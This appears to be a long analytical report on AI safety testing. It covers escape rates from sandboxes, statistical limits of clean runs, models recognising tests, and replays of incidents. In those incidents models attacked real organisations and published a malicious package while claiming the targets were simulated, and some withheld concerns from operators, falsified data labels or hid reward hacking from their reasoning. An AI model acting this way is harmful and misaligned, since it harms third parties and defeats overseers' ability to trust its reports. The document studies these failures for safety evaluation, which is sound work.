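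Chance might explain the gap if the September test was small. Anthropic's account of the sandbox scenario gives the rates but not the number of runs. If Mythos 5.1 had a 12.7% chance of attempting a crossing in each run, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no attempts in 20 runs. With 150 runs, that chance would be less than one in a hundred million. Unless the sandbox test was very small, the difference must come largely from how Anthropic built and scored the two tests.

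The model could not finish the September task without crossing the boundary, and the scenario was meant to test whether it would push past clear limits. A careful model can recognise that the task is impossible within those limits and say so. In Siren, by contrast, the bait would help with the task, and the model may never consider the boundary. An agent told to search thoroughly can go through a gap in the sandbox as one more step in the search. Mythos 5.1 may be good at stopping at an obvious barrier and much worse at noticing a boundary when nothing blocks the way.

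Siren and the auditor may also have differed in how much permission they gave the agent. Some of Siren's text gives the agent broad authority over its machine, and removing such text, or the request for a thorough search, had a large effect on most of the models. If the auditor never used similar wording, it would have missed the crossings that such wording causes, even if it pushed hard in other ways.

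Differences in scoring may widen the gap. Anthropic's September measure counted concrete attempts to cross the boundary, so a grader applying it strictly might not count an agent that went through an opening without effort. Siren's graders record any access outside and then assess what the agent did with it. But scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because an agent that takes and misuses outside material has usually done something most graders would call a crossing.

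Siren used working sandboxes with built-in weaknesses, whereas the September scenarios used a simulated boundary. A model may behave differently when it doubts that a boundary is real.

No published work separates these explanations. To do so directly, researchers could take the Siren scenarios in which Mythos 5.1 went wrong and change one feature at a time, first making the task impossible without the bait, then removing the grant of authority, until the rate of crossing fell toward zero. Mythos 5.1 behaves better in both tests than Mythos 5, the only other model that appears in both. But the results differ on whether its remaining rate of crossing is negligible, and how far to trust a report of no escape attempts depends on that rate.

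### How much a count of zero can show

The earlier example of 300 clean runs was evidence against escape rates of 1% or higher. A general formula gives the highest rate that is still plausible after any number of clean runs. Let *p* be the chance that the model attempts an escape in one run, and suppose that the *n* runs are independent. The chance of seeing no attempts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

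(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

For 150 runs with no escape attempts, the upper bound on the attempt rate is 3/150, or 2%. For 1,700 such runs, it is 3/1,700, or about 0.18%. A model with a rate above the bound would attempt escape at least once in more than 95% of tests of that size. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero.

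The same reasoning applies to the Hugging Face replay, where the reward-hacking model attacked in 38% of runs. The error bar on that figure runs from roughly 26% to 52%, which is about what 19 attacks in 50 runs would give. If the ordinary models also had about 50 runs each, their attack rates could still be as high as about 6%, even though none of them attacked. That is well below 38%, so the difference from the reward-hacking model holds, but it does not establish that the attack is rare enough to ignore.

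Even a low rate of escape attempts matters because developers run so many tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company runs cybersecurity evaluations "many thousands of times", and that these are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they reward models for persistently probing their surroundings and working around obstacles. A tester would need about 30,000 runs without an escape attempt to rule out rates above one in ten thousand.

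The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Siren's 1,700 scenarios are combinations built on only 26 sandboxes, about 65 for each. If a model behaves much the same way in a given sandbox whatever the job, those 65 results are closer to repeated measurements of one thing than to 65 separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where the sandbox alone determines the outcome, the effective number of trials would be 26 and the upper bound about 11%.

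Statisticians have a standard correction for cases in between. If each group has *m* members and the correlation between results in the same group is *r*, the effective sample is *n* divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With groups of 65 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,700 scenarios count as about 230 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.18% to 1.3%. A tester can't estimate the correlation from results that are all zero, because they don't vary, and would have to estimate it from other models that did sometimes cross.

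Grading errors loosen the bound further. If the graders detect only 80% of real attempts, the bound becomes 3 divided by 0.8*n*, which raises it from 2% to 2.5%. The change is modest, provided the missed attempts resemble the detected ones. If a grader consistently misses one type of crossing, its reports will show none of that type no matter how many runs there are.

A larger limitation is that the bound applies only to runs with the same mix of situations as the test. Suppose a model never tries to escape in 1,700 independent scenarios, none of which tells it to search thoroughly. Suppose also that 2% of its real tasks include such an instruction, and that it tries to escape in a quarter of those. Its real rate is then 2% × 25%, or 0.5%, nearly three times the upper bound from the test.

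Siren's own results support this worry, since seemingly minor changes in wording moved the rates by 20 points or more. Siren's sandboxes are deliberately weak and its bait is deliberately useful, and most agents will meet neither on an ordinary day. That is a reason to think the rate is lower in real use, but it depends on knowing where the agents will work, which we can't learn from the number of clean runs.

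Anthropic ran into this limit with Mythos 5. Its audits before release gave no warning that the model would do anything as serious as its later attack on real systems. The company had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise showed signs of being both simulated and real and could not be solved within its scope. More clean runs of the old tests would have lowered the upper bound, but the bound would still not have covered that situation.

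## Whether the model knew it was being tested

Clean runs are also weaker evidence if the model could tell they were tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. Suppose the bird-counting agent finds the open drive, writes that it looks like a trap, and leaves it alone. The run counts as clean, but it is weak evidence of what the agent would do with a drive it believed was real. Or suppose the agent writes that the charity is obviously invented, so the unpublished counts belong to nobody, and copies them. That run counts against the model, although the agent might have left a real colleague's files alone.

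### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest method is to look for suspicions that a model voices without prompting. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had a language model scan each transcript for such suspicions, and people checked the transcripts it flagged. They counted any mention of a test, even a hypothetical one. Models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real, so the count can overstate how often suspicion affected their behaviour.

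A model's written reasoning can also understate its suspicion that it is being tested, because it need not write down what it suspects. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in those runs, but AISI could not read its chain of thought, so the lack of mentions is almost no evidence that it suspected nothing. A similar problem may be growing with models whose reasoning testers can read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write incriminating things there. If later models mention fewer suspicions, they may have fewer or may just write fewer of them down.

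Testers can instead ask the model directly, either by interrupting the task or after it ends. This can reveal much that the model didn't volunteer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put Mythos 5 through simulated hacking exercises that were really tests of its conduct. It considered that possibility in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time.

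The higher figure may be too high, because a model may work out the answer only when someone asks, too late to affect what it did earlier. The wording of the question also matters. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often drew a different response from a specific one about whether the model was connected to the real internet.

A third method uses a question with a known right answer. Souly and colleagues gave models two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. Guessing would be right half the time. They varied the order of the transcripts and the wording of the question so that a habit of picking the first transcript would not be mistaken for skill. This measures how well a model can recognise a test under favourable conditions. An agent at work has only its own transcript and may never consider whether it is being tested.

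None of these methods shows whether recognising a test changes what the model does. Researchers can investigate this by altering the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They look for a pattern in those numbers that is stronger when the text suggests a test, then strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model works and see whether its behaviour changes. Souly and colleagues cite a paper on steering test awareness, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025).

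This kind of experiment can give evidence of cause, but only researchers with access to the model's internals can run it. The pattern may also represent related ideas, such as fiction or danger, so a change in behaviour could come from those instead. The model may also still recognise the test in a way the researchers have not suppressed. Researchers can also read internal activity without altering it. Anthropic does this with a tool that translates the activity into ordinary language, but warns that the text is sometimes made up.

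### AISI's case study of four models

An April 2026 case study by Souly and colleagues shows why a clean result should be reported with a measure of how aware the model was of being tested. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant and had opportunities to do its work badly on purpose. Another AI model generated fake messages from colleagues and fake command results. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the work would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user.

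The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but people reviewed a sample of those and judged every one a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, but they did so openly.

The researchers had put a lot of work into making the setting convincing. They imitated the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compared the results with transcripts of AISI staff using the real product. When the simulated agent did the same ordinary jobs as the real one, most models did no better than guessing at which transcript came from a test, and the best was right 62% of the time. On the sabotage scenarios, however, the three Claude models could tell the tests from real use. (The researchers did not give GPT-5 this exercise.)

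The simulated surroundings were therefore good enough, and the test was recognisable mostly from its tasks. Models often pointed out that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because developers have probably not yet given models the most worrying tasks in real use. They add that a model's suspicion need not invalidate a test. If the same kind of task came up in real work, the model would probably be just as suspicious, and the test would still represent its behaviour fairly.

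That argument also applies to staged temptations such as Siren. A useful credential left just outside a weak sandbox may look planted. If engineers often leave credentials in such places, a model may be just as wary of real ones. But if the test contains a coincidence that almost never happens in practice, the model's suspicion would arise only in the test.

Without being asked, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Rates like these depend on how testers count. The AI model running the scenario could rewind a conversation and try again, and it often did so when the tested model refused or became suspicious. The final versions therefore contained fewer suspicions than the earlier ones. A developer who reports only the final versions can truthfully give a low rate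 for a model that voiced many suspicions in earlier versions.

Souly and colleagues treat their results as only initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage only when it is highly confident of not being caught. A model that can recognise the tests could have that confidence in real work but never in their scenarios.

AISI's experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, suggests that it is hard to remove every clue that a model is being tested. Researchers ran the agent in a sandbox and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. It identified the institute from ordinary technical details. Network settings and security certificates contained the institute's name, a username pointed to an employee, and an internal service listed more than a thousand customised models whose names reflected AISI's research. The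 agent also worked out which company supplied the computers.

The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation. The agent was following an instruction to investigate, so this is evidence only of what an agent can find out. AISI warns that removing still more detail could backfire, because an empty environment can itself be a sign of a test.

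### When a model often suspects a test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra in six staged environments. According to OpenAI's system card, the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The rise may have begun before Astra, because GPT-5.6 Sol came between the two models and Apollo could not see Sol's chain of thought.

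Astra also appeared far more honest than Sol. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for Sol. However, Apollo does not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because it had only three days for its tests and the rates of test awareness were high.

Discarding the runs in which the model suspected a test also raises the upper bound on its rate of escape attempts. For 150 clean runs, the bound was 2%. If the model suspected a test in half of them, 75 runs remain and the bound doubles to 4%. If it suspected a test in 142 of them, the other eight can rule out only rates above about 31%. The remaining runs may also be the least useful, because a strong temptation is more likely to look staged and the tester may be left with runs in which there was little to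 tempt the model.

OpenAI made a similar exclusion in a more natural setting. It took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both Astra and Sol continue each one with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for seriously misaligned behaviour and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. Astra voiced awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had done so, Astra had about 57% fewer flagged continuations than Sol.

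This is fairly good evidence that voiced suspicion does not explain Astra's improvement on everyday work, though unvoiced suspicion could still explain some of it. Astra was suspicious much less often here than in Apollo's environments, probably in part because everyday coding contains few situations as tempting as those in an escape test.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to an escape test is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system, which the models had no permission to attack. At the maximum reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Both models also wrote much more about how OpenAI might be grading or monitoring them than they did in the everyday tasks. Astra mostly wrote about whether the problem was impossible on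 purpose. OpenAI says testers can treat evaluations with a lot of such reasoning much like ones that a model saw during training. Astra may have made no substantial attacks because it respected the boundary, because it correctly guessed the purpose of the exercise, or both.

### Bias in both directions

The term "evaluation awareness" covers two different suspicions, which a model can hold at the same time. It may think that its surroundings are fake, so breaking into a computer would harm nobody. Or it may think that someone is judging its conduct, so breaking in could count against it. The first belief would tend to make misbehaviour more common in tests than in real use, and the second would tend to make it rarer.

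When a report says a model made no escape attempts, the main worry is that the model suspected a test of its obedience. A model that thinks its sandbox is a toy, and doesn't think anyone cares whether it stays inside, has less reason than usual to hold back. If it stays inside, that is better evidence of restraint than if a model that suspects such a test does so. Reports that give only one overall figure for awareness don't distinguish these two cases.

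The belief that the environment is simulated matters more when a developer is explaining away bad results. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, and they were correct.

But to tell whether the belief made any difference, we also need to know how often the models expressed it in harmless runs. Suppose a model calls its surroundings fake in 98% of all its runs and this has no effect on what it does. If 45 of 150 runs were harmful, there would still be a 40% chance that all 45 contained such a statement. If the model made the statement in only half of its runs, the same pattern would almost never occur by chance, and the belief would look much more like a cause of the harm, or at least something correlated with it.

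Even a strong link would not show how the model would treat a real target, because a model can wrongly conclude that a real target is fake. Mythos 5 made this mistake in the July incident at AISI, when it tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI then tested whether that belief had affected what the agent did.

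### The replay of AISI's July incident

AISI published the results on 23 October 2026, in the technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues and a shorter post, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). When the transcript of a long agent run outgrows what the model can process, the software routinely replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers edited one of these summaries, from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.

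Their edits stated or implied that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that Mythos 5 was on the real internet. They inserted as many as 16 of these edits, in varying combinations. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

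With about four of the edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every replay. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it continued the attack in only three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the result is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop is clear. Telling the model not to attack worked much better than giving it facts from which it should have concluded that it shouldn't.

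In Anthropic's experiments on a different Mythos 5 incident, however, the model stopped using its original route of attack in every replay when researchers added a line to the latest command output saying that the server was live on the public internet. It still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays. The added line was among the last things the model had read, whereas AISI's facts were part of a long summary of earlier work. Where a fact appears may therefore matter as much as how clearly it is stated.

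Other models had the same gap between words and actions. AISI compared seven, leaving out GPT-6 Astra because that model suspected a simulation too often for its results to mean much. Six frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The finding depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

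The models often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. Mythos 5, for example, inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often the models used them. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones from the same company. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

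Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task. If they are right, a model's statement that nothing is real may be as much a result of its decision to attack as a cause of it, so testers should hesitate to accept it as an excuse. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects it is in a simulation.

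Their own replays were also simulations, and they began midway through an attack the model had already planned, which may explain some of its persistence. But Mythos 5 had behaved the same way towards a real person in July, so at least for this model, the result is unlikely to be just a product of the simulation.

### Why newer models attacked less

To find out how common the behaviour was, AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each gave the model a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it, and AISI tracked whether the model attacked outsiders instead. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reason it most often gave for stopping before that point. The last column shows how often the model stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

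| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
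| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful | 89% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the scores mean different things. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks on outsiders. When it stopped there, it mainly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have carried them out. Opus 5.5 never got as far as developing and testing an attack.

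Models' suspicion that the environment was fake or a test may have biased the attack rate upward for OpenAI's models and downward for Anthropic's. Across OpenAI's three models, attacks became more common as the models more often declared their surroundings fake. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less and were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment. Neither pattern proves a cause. OpenAI's newer models are also more skilled, which AISI suggests may partly explain the rise in attacks.

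An AISI test described in OpenAI's system card also suggests that disbelief was not Astra's only reason for attacking. The model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, but in only two of 500 when the testers ruled it out more explicitly. A model that attacked only because it thought nothing was real would have had little reason to behave differently, unless it took the added rule as a hint that someone was checking its obedience.

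AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement in Anthropic's newer models to better alignment, because the models' awareness of being tested rose so much at the same time (Järviniemi et al.). Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). These positions are compatible, since AISI does not deny that training may have helped, although XenoSpectrum presents them as a disagreement.

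Anthropic has some direct evidence for its view. In September it reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It measured this on a test it had kept out of training. Because the researchers changed the training themselves, the result is better evidence that the training caused the improvement than a comparison of successive released models would be. But the result concerns reasoning rather than attacks, and a model might recognise that test as well.

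The newer models mostly wrote that attacking was out of scope or harmful, which also favours Anthropic's explanation. But a model might write the same thing if it thought someone was grading its ethics.

The easiest experiment that could help separate the explanations would be to tell Mythos 5 outright that the exercise tests its alignment. If it still attacked in around 60% of runs, awareness alone would be a poor explanation for the newer models' restraint. If it stopped, that would show that awareness can cause a drop that large, though something else might have caused the drop in the newer models.

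Researchers with access to the newer models could weaken the internal activity linked to recognising a test and run the challenges again. If the attacks returned, that would support AISI's concern, provided the change had not disrupted the models in some other way. If attacks stayed rare and the models also became worse at identifying tests when asked, Anthropic's explanation would be much more plausible. Testers could also build scenarios from real work, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks, to make them harder to recognise as tests.

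However, training might have increased both awareness and good behaviour. A model that practises on many simulated dilemmas may learn both to respect boundaries and to recognise a simulated dilemma. Anthropic is in the best position to separate these effects. It could train two models that differ only in whether they received the new alignment exercises, then compare how often they attack in situations that neither recognises as a test.

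## What the model says about its own actions

Most evidence about what a model recognised or believed comes from its own words, either in its chain of thought or in its answers to questions. Anthropic's July explanation of its incidents relied on this kind of evidence. Six weeks later, after testing the explanation, the company withdrew part of it.

### The July claim and the September correction

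On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden flag. Anthropic had wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and it explained that "Claude believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation". It added that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself or deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of the incidents. (A model exfiltrates itself by copying its own weights to another machine.) Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

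Anthropic published the correction in a much longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", which it had made "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which limited its first analysis. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

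Several of the July claims don't depend on belief and still stand. The models went online through an open connection. Nothing in the September assessment suggests that a model copied itself, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight.

The claim about escape is harder to assess, because Anthropic neither repeated nor withdrew it. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to open accounts with outside services so that it could publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Those actions count as an escape attempt under the broad definition, which ignores what the agent knew. The July sentence excludes them only because it includes the word "deliberately", and whether that word is justified depends on what the model believed. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model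 to hold a belief. The sentence may still be true, but Anthropic no longer has the evidence it thought it had.

One encouraging detail from July also looks weaker. Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it recognised a real company. But when the researchers restarted that model from the same point and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic now says the original stop may have been lucky. If each ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would need about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is the case.

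### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic's main method in September, which it had also used in July, was to read the models' actions alongside their written reasoning. The method's stated limitation is that models can leave things out, but the Mythos 5 transcript also shows how a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from the reasoning a model does write down.

The model wrote that a check on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. Anthropic knew about this passage in July and described it in its first post. Anthropic took the conclusion as the model's belief without testing whether the evidence supported it.

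In a September test, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each command result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described 72% as belonging to the simulation and did not address the question in the other 27%.

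The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original was working on a task and had no particular reason to comment. The copies also lacked the prompt, which had told the original that it had no internet access. If the original relied on that statement, it had some reason to treat a genuine security certificate as a good imitation.

Those differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The internal research model had received the same false information, yet it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real. During that period it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% when a separate copy judged the same items one by one. It still reached the wrong conclusion, but it had at least looked into the question, whereas Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test. (Anthropic cautions that the research model's figure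 comes only from the part of the run in which it was debating the question, which makes it look better than Mythos 5.)

Mythos 5 also wrote in five places that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. That could indicate indifference to real harm, but all five comments concerned practical matters, and none came while the model was considering a harmful action.

Anthropic did not find evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. But a sincere but biased account leads someone relying on the transcript to the same wrong conclusion as a lie, and a search for signs of lying may miss it.

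### Asking follow-up questions

The researchers also reopened the transcripts at chosen points and questioned the models about their actions, repeating each question as often as they liked.

Mythos 5 was connected to the real internet throughout, but its answers about whether its actions might affect real systems depended heavily on when it was asked. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, around the 70th action, it acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. The figure fell to around 15% by about the 250th action and was near zero when the model published its package, around the 1,400th, so a tester who asked only then would have heard almost nothing but denials. The figure jumped to about 40% after the software replaced the transcript with a summary for the second time.

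Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% of ordinary answers). An honest report shouldn't depend on who will read it, so the increase suggests that the model was withholding some of its concerns from people. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, and promising privacy does not solve the problem, since the model still did not acknowledge possible harm in 73% of its private answers.

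When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated and that there was no risk. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had been given no new evidence. Anthropic concludes that when a model's answers contradict each other like this, at least one of them can't be an honest report of its beliefs.

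The method's main limitation is that answers depend on how the question is worded, and this affects confessions as well as denials. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. The second question strongly hinted at the right answer. The researchers also told the internal research model that it had been explaining away signs that the situation was real, and asked whether that was biased. It agreed at least partly in every answer. Both models may have been recognising a real mistake, but an agreeable model might also confess to whatever its questioner suggested.

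A frank answer also doesn't mean that a model will behave well. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the older models' transcripts to continue, and when asked, it admitted nearly every time that the reasoning in them was biased. But when the researchers restarted it at the point where the internal research model had begun to engage its neighbours' systems, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Its admissions were also about another model's actions, which may be easier to admit than its own.

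### Testing the explanation by editing the transcript

Resampling is more informative because it can test a model's stated reason. If a model attacks a target because it thinks the target is fake, evidence that the target is real should make it stop.

Such evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. The researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the system was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added signs. It still went ahead in about 45%, much the same as before. In one replay it noted that the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and wrote "proceeding regardless".

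Mythos 5's beliefs about whether its targets were simulated may still have played some part. In the earlier replays, one blunt line stating that the server was live on the public internet always stopped the original route of attack. The model therefore seems to have avoided targets that it could not take for simulated, while using any remaining doubt as a reason to continue. This is very different from the July account, in which the model simply held a false belief and acted on it.

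Opus 4.7 gave a different reason. It wrote plainly that it had found a real website with real users, but assumed the site was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched. The researchers tested this by adding evidence about either whether the company was real or whether the model had permission. The table shows how often the model then acted against the company.

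| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to get past a login, or scanned | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice from the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, as one would expect if the model already thought it was real. Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference. Opus 4.7's explanation therefore predicted its behaviour fairly well, unlike Mythos 5's.

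These experiments were probably small. The exact percentages fit 48 replays per row. If that is the number, 69% and 67% differ by a single replay, and the zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The operator's message is a less useful test than the notice, because the model may have been obeying an order without changing its mind.

A model's explanation of its actions can be accurate and still be a poor excuse for them. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the attack, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. It seems to have relied on an assumption about permission that it rarely examined.

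The internal research model fell somewhere between the two. When the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the situation was real, it backed off in every replay, compared with 14% after a neutral sentence and none after a sentence stating that the internet was simulated. In another experiment, they restarted it at the point where its original target shut down and told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns every time. Its stated belief clearly affected what it did, but so did the lack of an acceptable way to stop.

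Like AISI's replays, Anthropic's were partly simulated and began after the model had chosen a direction. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient in one condition will usually be so in the other. The drop from 69% to 23% is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone.

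### Reading internal activity

Anthropic's fourth method uses two tools to examine Mythos 5's internal activity, rather than relying on what the model writes. The first, a natural language autoencoder, is the translator of internal activity mentioned earlier. The second, the template lens, measures how closely the activity at a given point resembles the average activity just before a particular word.

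Both tools found faint signs that the model had doubts it did not write down. The template lens picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real. Among 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, 103 showed stable signs of rationalisation.

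The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the template lens only scores a single word. Anthropic also offers an innocent reading of the 103 answers. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe that text. The figure of 44 actions would be more informative alongside a count of how often the tool describes a truly simulated exercise as real, since it might sometimes do that too.

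Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive by themselves, which seems right. Like the follow-up questions and the comparison with isolated evidence, they suggest biased reasoning, but they add little to the case for it.

### Why Anthropic still trusts the model's words most

Anthropic had just corrected itself for relying on the chain of thought and follow-up answers, but it still says that it trusts these methods the most, because "they are the methods researchers have the most experience interpreting". That reason has some merit. Researchers know many of the ways in which written reasoning misleads, and they know much less about the errors of a tool that translates internal activity into prose.

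Written reasoning also supplied some of the most damaging evidence in these cases. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was real. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI said that a model that bypassed a security scanner was explicit about doing so, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause them. Volunteered admissions like these deserve more weight than excuses, because a model trying to look good would have no reason to make them.

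A model's words can be inaccurate however experienced the reader is. Anthropic acknowledges that both methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it faithfully. If it doesn't, its chain of thought and its answers may well be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them is little extra evidence that either is right. A model's reasoning can mislead automated readers too, as Mythos 5's misled one of Anthropic's own monitors.

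Experience can also go out of date, because training can change what models write. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this accident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

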